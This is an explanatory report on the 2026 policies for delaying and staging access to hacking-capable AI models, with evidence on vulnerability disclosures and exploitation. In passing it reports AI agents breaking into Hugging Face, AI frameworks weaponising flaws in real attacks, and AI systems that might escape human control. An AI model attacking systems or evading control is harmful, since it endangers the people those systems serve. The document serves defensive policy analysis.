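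Delaying a training run can delay the finished model by less than the length of the delay, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Suppose that a run takes 90 days, and that six more weeks of research make training 30% more efficient (both figures are invented). The run then takes 69 days, so the model is finished only 21 days late even though training started six weeks late. A developer can also improve an existing model during the delay, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3.

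Competition can shorten the delay further. If the leading developer waits D days and its nearest rival is g days behind, the world gets the capability later by

min(D, g)

days, as long as the rival's work doesn't depend on the leader's. With a rival 90 days behind, a 42-day delay holds the world back by 42 days. With a rival ten days behind, it does so by only ten, and a delay by a company that was not going to be first has no effect. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 days, the average is 32 days, and it falls to 16 if the company would have been first only half the time.

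Rivals' progress depends partly on the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good argument for a delay that covers all the leading American developers, but if only one of them waits, a follower can still copy the others.

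A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect than postponing one training run. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how such a wait would affect two milestones, and Gould and Bostock used a model from Lifland's group to estimate its effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

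| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the first two estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each generation of models before it can be used to speed up work on the next. They are still modest, since researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. These estimates all depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

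In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". He hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock point out that the 60-day wait provides only about a third of a year. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to help reach that agreement, whereas Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

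The two-to-three-day estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out much of what Anthropic wanted the six weeks for. Better security would make the next model harder to steal, even if a rival built an equivalent on the original schedule. The developer gets all six weeks to improve its security, while a power company preparing for the first dangerous model from any laboratory may gain only a few days.

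The release pause keeps new models from customers, but unless the developer also restricts its own use of them, its researchers can use a withheld model to build a stronger one. Outside defenders might then face a larger jump in ability when the developer resumes releases.

### What defenders can do without the tool

An embargo gives outside defenders no advantage in tools over attackers, but they can still use the time to prepare. Britain built better radar, and banks could have dropped voice authentication. A hospital that learns a hacking model is coming can isolate its old scanners and practise installing patches faster. None of this requires access to the model, but the hospital needs a reason to start before the embargo ends.

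Finding unknown flaws is much harder with only a warning. Mozilla could have sped up its browser updates after hearing about Mythos Preview, but it would not have learned from the announcement where to find the flaws it fixed with the model's help. Anthropic could have searched Firefox and sent Mozilla the results, much as OpenAI published text generated by GPT-2 while holding back the model. But Anthropic would then have had to do this for every important program, with fewer people who knew the code.

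An embargo also risks the "offensive overhang" that *Asymmetry by Design* warns of. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview and the flaws it found entirely to itself, Mozilla might have had to wait for GLM-5.3 to find many of them, and attackers could have downloaded that model on the same day as Mozilla.

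## What happened when defenders got a hacking-capable model first?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, including Mozilla, while attackers had nothing comparable, so Mozilla did not have to wait for GLM-5.3. The largest of these organisations then disclosed many more flaws in their products than before and fixed them about as quickly. It is much harder to tell whether this prevented any attacks.

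### From early access to public release

According to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026), Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell. When Anthropic announced the programme, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

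Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and offers up to $100 million in credits for using the model. All twelve are headquartered in the United States, and together they make much of the world's software for phones, browsers, cloud services and networks. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations taking part. Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

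IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the programme. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In mid-June the US government issued an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the directive as suspending all access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, says the government limited access to citizens and Anthropic then suspended Fable 5. Neither account mentions Mythos Preview. By October Anthropic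 was offering newer models of this class to vetted security professionals in three tiers, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

The partners therefore had head starts of very different lengths.

| Who got access | When | Days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | March, for many of them | More than 143 |
| About 40 other organisations | 7 April | 143 |
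| IBM | 19 May | 101 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June at the earliest | 87 at most |
| General public (Fable 5, with safeguards) | 9 June | 80 |

The shorter head start matters most for the power and water companies that joined in June. If a plant patches only during one planned shutdown a year, the chance that the shutdown falls within the head start is about 24% for 87 days and 39% for 143. Anthropic may have thought the utilities had longer. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, but Z.ai published one in less than three.

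### Was the model as good as Anthropic said?

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the first independent tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the institute later used to test open-weight models. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

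The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Many security experts still thought Anthropic was overselling the model. Six days after the announcement, Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. The security firm Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, the model at first found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer, Stenberg,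 saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

Schneier still thought the danger was real. He expected AI to transform hacking, if it had not already, and considered Anthropic's model just one example. He also pointed out that finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it. That gives defenders an advantage for now, which he expected to shrink as stronger models became public.

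Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the evidence for the two skills separately. Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploitation. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable because testers had used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

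Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was than its predecessors at finding flaws. Mozilla rated it as good as elite human researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But the partners had also started spending far more on searching, partly with Anthropic's credits, and nobody had published a comparison with an older model on the same budget. Aisle's experiments don't settle the question either, because recognising a flaw someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage at finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

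The model also needed skilled users. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early adopters who still had to direct the models and check their results. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos' abilities.

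What Anthropic achieved by withholding Mythos Preview depends partly on whether older models could find most of the same flaws. If they could, attackers could have been finding those flaws too, and the partners' main advantage was money and staff. Paying people to search with public models might have led to many of the same repairs without delaying the new model's release. But attackers would still have lacked a cheap way to turn the flaws into exploits, a task at which Mythos Preview was clearly better than older models.

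### Comparing firms with and without access

The most thorough study of the programme's effects so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk compared 13 organisations that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, including Huawei, Lenovo and home-router makers such as Tenda. For each organisation, Mosk counted the vulnerabilities in its products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

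Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed rather than how large its numbers were. Suppose that a partner goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while Chinese firms go from ten to 15 (invented figures). The partner's disclosures have tripled, but they would have risen by half anyway if it had followed the Chinese trend, so the method credits access with doubling them. The equation is

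log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access + error

where N is the number of vulnerabilities for one firm in one month. The term α is the firm's usual level, and δ covers anything that affects all firms in that month. The variable "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so for Chinese firms it is always 0. Mosk adds 1 to N because many firms have months with no disclosures, and zero has no logarithm.

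The partners disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). Mosk puts the increase at about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month, on top of an average of 29. The estimate is uncertain because it covers only 13 firms, and a method designed for such small groups gives a range from 40% to 240% more disclosures. Disclosures of flaws that can do above-average damage grew about two and a half times, so the rise was not limited to trivial bugs.

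Two checks support the result. The effect disappeared when Mosk pretended that the programme had started a year earlier. Leaving out any single partner still gave an increase of at least about 100%, so no one company explains it. But in absolute numbers, Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the partners' extra disclosures.

| Average disclosures per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
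|---|---|---|---|
| Google (partner) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft (partner) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple (partner) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation (partner) | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a named partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Tenda (barred) | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei (barred) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

### Did Chinese disclosure change?

The comparison would be misleading if a stricter policy had led China to start holding back flaws after April 2026, because that would have lowered the Chinese figures and made the partners' increase look larger than it was. Since 2021, Chinese rules have already required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix is available.

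Mosk looked for signs of this in how flaws in Chinese products became public. Researchers outside China can publish such flaws through independent bodies without the maker's cooperation. If Chinese firms had started withholding flaws, their own disclosures would have fallen and the share coming from independent bodies would have risen. Instead, the firms' disclosures rose from 46 a month to 62, and the independent share barely changed, from 63% to 61%. The number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products also rose, from 50 a month to 57.

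These checks make a major change in policy unlikely, although no public record would show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database. The data also have an unrelated gap, because VulDB, which publishes many of the flaws in Chinese products, handled 172 in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. This gap may have somewhat exaggerated the partners' lead in early summer.

### How much was due to Mythos Preview?

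Chinese firms were cut off from all of Anthropic's models, and Mosk notes that they could not use OpenAI's either, so the doubling partly measures the advantage of having American AI. The partners could also use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February on, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. This may be too low, since many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the calculation attributes March's gains to the February change.

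Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. This comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have joined in June. It shows an increase of only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. The two comparisons are broadly consistent, because the partners' lead over Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at roughly 27% and 68%. Most of that lead developed later, when Fable 5 and other strong models were available to many firms outside the programme. Oracle's disclosures, for example, rose more than tenfold between spring and summer.

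Anthropic never named the 40 or so extra organisations that got Mythos Preview in April, so some of the 26 firms may have had it all along. Epoch AI lists Cloudflare, one of the 26, among the Glasswing partners that had reported on the model by 11 June. If several others also had access, the comparison understates the model's effect.

The average partner disclosed about 86 more flaws a month after getting access to the model than before.

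| Who found the flaws | Per partner per month before | After | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's own staff | 4 | 32 | 32% |
| Outside researchers | 18 | 54 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 26% |

The number of flaws found by the partners' own staff rose eightfold, which is the best sign that Mythos Preview helped them. But outside researchers, who did not have the model, account for more of the total increase than the staff do. Most of the flaws found by outsiders were credited to people who had no credited finds in 2024, and public AI tools probably helped many of those people.

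Anthropic chose partners with large security teams and a lot of code to search, so they were probably better placed to use the model than most companies. A small software maker might gain less from it. For the partners, an increase of about 50% in the first months seems a safer estimate of what Mythos Preview added than a doubling.

### Did the fixes keep up?

If a model helps a company find twice as many flaws, its engineers may fall behind on repairs. Mosk tested this with flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which records the day it tells a software maker about a flaw and the day the fix comes out. Before partners had the model, they typically took about 110 days to release a fix. Afterwards they did not slow down relative to other makers, and a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely given the data. The developers who package Linux for users also kept up, releasing fixes a median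 of one day after flaws were published.

These figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The 13 firms in the study published about 470 extra flaws a month, so they would need about 21 months to publish 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from all the partners and some makers fix flaws without publishing them. But a partner could keep up with its published flaws while a much larger private backlog grew. Unpaid maintainers were in a worse position, as the few hundred fixes in Anthropic's open-source figures show.

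Mosk also could not observe when users installed the fixes. Mozilla could send its 271 Firefox fixes to most users through automatic updates, but Cisco's customers may have to schedule downtime before they can install a fix for network equipment.

### Were fewer flaws exploited?

Before the programme, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days. The comparison with the 26 large firms outside China gives a similar result.

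| Share of partners' flaws exploited | Before (first comparison) | Change relative to Chinese firms | Before (second comparison) | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication (zero-days) | 1.2% | −0.8 points | 1.4% | −0.9 points |
| Within one month | 1.4% | −0.9 points | 1.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Within three months | 1.7% | −0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9% | −1.2 points |

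The shares from before the programme differ between the two comparisons because the first starts in October 2025 and the second in January 2024.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If a company publishes 500 flaws one year and attackers exploit seven, the share is 1.4%. If it publishes 1,100 the next year and attackers again exploit seven, the share is about 0.6%. The share has fallen by almost 0.8 points, nearly as much as Mosk found, even though no attacks were prevented.

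The number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Both before and after the launch, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With so few cases, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%. Mosk therefore calls the falling share suggestive rather than established, and does not claim that the programme prevented attacks.

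The same caution applies to zero-days. People often discover a zero-day because they noticed an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually not known to be in use. Adding hundreds of such flaws lowers the proportion of flaws that are zero-days, even if attackers carry on as before.

A widely used system for predicting attacks rated the extra flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. The number of partners' flaws with publicly available attack code also rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large firms. Yet attackers did not exploit noticeably more flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. If so, publishing more flaws did little immediate harm, but attackers with a better model could exploit many more of them.

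Benefits may also take longer than six months to appear. Before the programme began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The partners disclosed about 2,800 extra flaws over those six months. At the rediscovery rates from 2017, outsiders would have found about 160 to 560 of these within a year, but most of those outsiders would not have been attackers, and some of the flaws would have been useless in an attack. The programme might therefore prevent only a handful of attacks each year, which a study of this size could easily miss.

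Most of the study period also came before attackers had an equivalent open-weight model. The one-month results include flaws published up to the end of August, so they cover about a month after the release of GLM-5.3. The three-month comparison with the large non-Chinese firms ends almost exactly at the release.

### Did attacks rise once attackers had a similar model?

Market-wide figures show that the surge in published flaws extended far beyond Glasswing's partners. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 severe flaws published by 21 major organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals across all organisations that publish flaws.

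| Month in 2026 | All published flaws | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 |
| April | 5,650 | 2,561 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| July | 9,757 | 5,422 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| September | 14,924 | 7,749 |
| October | 17,004 | 8,491 |

The total showed no obvious jump after GLM-5.3 was released at the end of August. It grew by 26% from July to August, 22% from August to September and 14% from September to October. Weeks or months can pass between finding a flaw and publishing it, so these figures may not yet include some flaws people found with GLM-5.3.

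Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, the same as in earlier years. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the new models were overhyped so far, but that giving them to defenders was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

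Other figures from the same months were less reassuring. According to Garrity, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may have been getting faster, but a surge in new flaws would also shorten the median, because a larger share of exploited flaws would be recent. Recorded Future's *June 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 60 flaws that needed urgent attention in June, 49% more than in May. Both sets of figures end before GLM-5.3 came out, so they can't show what happened once attackers had it.

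The growth in published flaws since then makes a rise in attacks possible but does not prove one. Epoch AI's monthly totals add up to about 66,000 published flaws from July to 21 November, almost twice as many as in the first half of the year. In the first half, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number published. If that ratio has held, attackers have started exploiting more than 900 flaws since the end of June. If they have instead kept to the earlier pace of about 80 a month, the ratio has fallen to about 0.6%.

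Only a monthly count of attacks for the second half could show which is closer to the truth, because the eight weeks before GLM-5.3 have to be separated from the months after it.

Reports from the autumn describe attackers using AI more effectively. In September, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. By November, Google had seen state-backed and criminal groups use multi-agent AI systems in real attacks, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with the model's developer, so investigators may never learn which model was used.

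A run of serious disclosures in October, including flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he took reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists many breaches and failures from the following weeks, including the loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Such a list can't show whether AI caused any of them, and some items, such as a failed router upgrade, were not attacks.

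One case shows how little time defenders may now have after a disclosure. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck published a large batch of its flaws on 8 November and set up vulnerable copies of the software as bait. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day and that 12 internet addresses produced more than 1,000 attacks over the following 23 days. The attackers may or may not have used AI, but a clinic that installs updates monthly would have been exposed for weeks.

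None of the OpenEMR flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. That catalogue gained 75 entries between April and June, according to SecPod's *What attackers actually exploited* (2026), while VulnCheck's list gained 495 in six months. Such lists count flaws that somebody noticed attackers using, not victims or damage, so a flaw used against one company adds as much to the total as one used against 10,000.

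A better test would compare products the partners had searched with similar products nobody had searched, before and after 28 August. If the head start worked, attacks should have grown more slowly on the searched products once GLM-5.3 was available. The three-month figures for flaws published in September won't be complete until the end of December.

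## Who should get a model first, and what should end the wait?

Most of the software that has not been searched with Mythos Preview was made by people who had no access to the model. Their customers face the same attackers as everyone else, so a developer with a dangerous model has to decide how many defenders get early access and how long everyone else must wait. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai made different decisions on both.

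### A small circle

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations. The best argument for starting small is that a few organisations write the software that almost everyone runs. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that has never heard of Mythos Preview gets the fix with its normal updates. Anthropic can also check fifty organisations more carefully than 5,000, and has fewer to investigate if something leaks.

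Giving vendors the model first works best for flaws in widely used products. It helps much less with weaknesses that exist only in one organisation's network, such as a badly configured firewall or a program that a hospital's own staff wrote years ago. Microsoft will not search for those, and the hospital cannot use the model to search for them until it has access.

### Vetted access for many

OpenAI wants a wider group of defenders to get early access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts that attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed and scale, sometimes with no human directing the attack, and says that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". If that is right, every month that a competent defender goes without the model leaves them less time to prepare with it.

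OpenAI had three levels of access by May, according to CyberScoop. In August it divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the filters that screen requests about hacking, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including writing exploits. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI verifies their identity and monitors what they do, and since September it has required individual members to use a hardware security key.

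The tiers differ greatly in what a member can do. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with requests for advanced hacking work.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers only the riskiest requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work. It does show that OpenAI gives a wide group access to the milder tool and a much narrower group access to the stronger one. The refusals matter to defenders, many of whom had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

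OpenAI was even more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A small group of Red customers got the model first, and the rest of the tier was due to get it over the next few weeks.

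A developer can also help more organisations without giving them the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists 16 security and consulting firms, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, that may use the restricted models on their customers' systems. Customers receive the findings without getting access to the model. This suits a hospital that has no security researchers but can pay for the service. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

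By November the American companies' access policies had become more similar. Anthropic had replaced its single access group with tiers, and Google was offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking. All three companies now give vetted professionals capabilities that they withhold from the public.

### Open weights after two weeks

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners on 14 August and to everyone two weeks later. According to Baptista and Chen at Reuters, Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and shouldn't depend on a few companies with closed models. Z.ai also offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws.

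The best evidence for this view comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that the safeguards on leading American models blocked the company's requests when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken in, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Membership of a vetted programme might have solved this, but the victim of an attack can't wait for a developer to approve an application. An open-weight model also lets defenders work on their own computers, without sending another company their private code or a list of unfixed flaws.

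Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or altered the model once the weights were public. So vetting could keep attackers out only during the two-week delay, and few organisations can find and fix many flaws and install the patches in that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety, so the delay may matter more as a precedent than for what defenders did with it.

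### Matching access to the danger

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers developers a way to choose between such policies. It describes three approaches to "differential access", with stricter approaches for models whose hacking abilities are more dangerous. The last column of the table gives the nearest example of each from 2026.

| Approach | Danger of the capability | Who gets access | Nearest example |
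|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders | GLM-5.3 |
| Manage Access | Medium | A controlled group, with some defenders given priority | Daybreak Blue |
| Deny by Default | Higher | Only selected defenders | Mythos Preview in April |

Defenders get access under all three, so the scheme doesn't include a full embargo. Developers are also supposed to consider a defender's role and maturity. A power company with no security researchers, for example, may be important enough to deserve access but unable to use it well without help.

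GLM-5.3 fits the scheme badly because Z.ai took the most open approach with a model that Anthropic considers about as dangerous as the one Anthropic restricted most tightly. The companies disagree partly about how dangerous these models are, but also about what a restriction achieves when others can build or obtain something similar.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent another way. A state can steal a model, copy it by distillation or build its own, while a volunteer who maintains a small program usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a restriction may mainly delay the defenders.

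Suppose that a group gets a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

A general release today would raise the group's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and treats amateur attackers as having almost no other way to get the capability.

| Group | Average time to get a substitute | Chance of having none after a year |
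|---|---|---|
| States and organised criminals | About 13 months | 39% |
| Small, scattered defenders | About 17 months | 50% |
| Amateur attackers | Very long | Close to 100% |

With these rates, release helps small defenders more than it helps skilled attackers, which supports Z.ai's position, but it helps amateur attackers most. The case for open weights therefore depends on whether the extra protection for thousands of small defenders outweighs the extra damage from thousands of amateurs, which we can't determine from the rates alone.

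Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent control by the developer, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. Immediate open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, and the defender-first window in 31%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. For example, permanent control came out best in 8% of combinations with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one.

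Permanent control won in only 2.5% of the cases with the least amateur misuse but in 38% of those with the most. Open weights with safeguards did much better when having many independent defenders added a lot of protection. So a developer deciding on access should measure what amateurs can do with the model and what small defenders achieve with it, since another benchmark score would show neither.

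### The costs of a narrow circle

All twelve of Anthropic's launch partners were American, and its terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk concludes that the restricted release created an inequality in software security between countries. This also exposes people outside China and Russia. A flaw in a router made by Tenda, a Chinese company, endangers its owner in any country, and attackers can use hijacked routers to attack other people. OpenAI's $1 billion programme also starts with American services and is to expand abroad later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

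Limiting early access to a small group also gives its members a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and early access to Mythos Preview gave them something their smaller competitors couldn't offer. That advantage gives members a reason to argue for a long wait, even if they no longer need one.

Giving more members access raises the risk of a leak. With the invented 1% chance per member used earlier, fifty members have about a 40% chance of at least one leak, and the roughly 200 members that Anthropic had after June have about an 87% chance. The damage depends on what leaks, since a developer can close a stolen account but can't take back a list of unfixed flaws. A developer can let many organisations use the model and still reduce the risk from leaked lists by showing each organisation only the flaws in its own systems.

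Access doesn't help defenders who can't afford to use it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that it may become too expensive for defenders to run the best models across everything they own, while attackers can choose one part to search. At $315 a scan, the price in the example curl's maintainer quoted, a company with 2,000 large applications would pay $630,000 to scan them all once. An attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. But if many companies use the same application, its maker can scan it once for all of them. Cost is therefore a good reason to give makers access first, and to subsidise organisations that rely on their own software.

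### Where the outside researchers went

Companies such as Microsoft and Google pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. After April 2026, those researchers competed with the companies' own staff, who had a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other makers' products. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, but had moved their work to code that Mythos Preview had not reached. The participating firms still received more outside reports in total because of reports from newcomers.

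This gives companies outside the programme some extra protection, but less than the percentages suggest. Suppose a researcher used to report ten flaws a year in the partners' products and two in other companies' (invented figures). After the move, the researcher reports about four in the partners' products and five in the others'. The other companies gain three reports a year, while the partners lose about six.

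Those researchers also had only public models. Researchers who live on bounties are likely to work on software whose makers pay for reports, so a small maker of hospital software with no bounty programme may hear from none of them. If a report arrives, the maker still has to write a fix and its customers have to install it. A maker that is slow to write the fix may even be worse off once the flaw becomes public.

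Attackers can also switch to firms outside the programme. Mosk found that the share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited fell relative to the share at other firms, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from such switching. If many attackers switched, the programme shifted some harm to people outside it.

### Using the time instead of stopping the spread

Deciding who gets access first eventually raises the question of when to let everyone in. Toner, who proposed the adaptation buffer in 2025, sees the wait as time to prepare. The buffer is the period between a clear forecast that attackers will get a capability and the day they have it. Bernardi and colleagues made a related case in 2024, urging more work on adapting to advanced AI alongside efforts to control it.

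Toner compares permanently restricting AI with controlling nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner argues that if the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking, as the cost of a fixed level of AI ability does, anyone with a large enough plot of land would eventually become a suspect.

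A developer can lengthen an adaptation buffer by keeping a model private for a while, which Toner supports. Forecasters can also make the buffer start earlier by convincing defenders that a capability is coming. If they had convinced power companies in January 2026 that a model like Mythos Preview was coming, the companies would have gained about three months without anyone withholding a model. The companies would also have needed a reason to act, since banks kept using voice authentication long after OpenAI warned them about it.

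Besides recovery plans, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the newest models into widely used defensive software. Most of this doesn't require early access to a particular model, so it would also help organisations that a developer hasn't given such access.

Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Several dangerous capabilities might arrive at once, or infrastructure might prove too hard to change in time. Somebody might also find a way to make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

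### What should end the wait?

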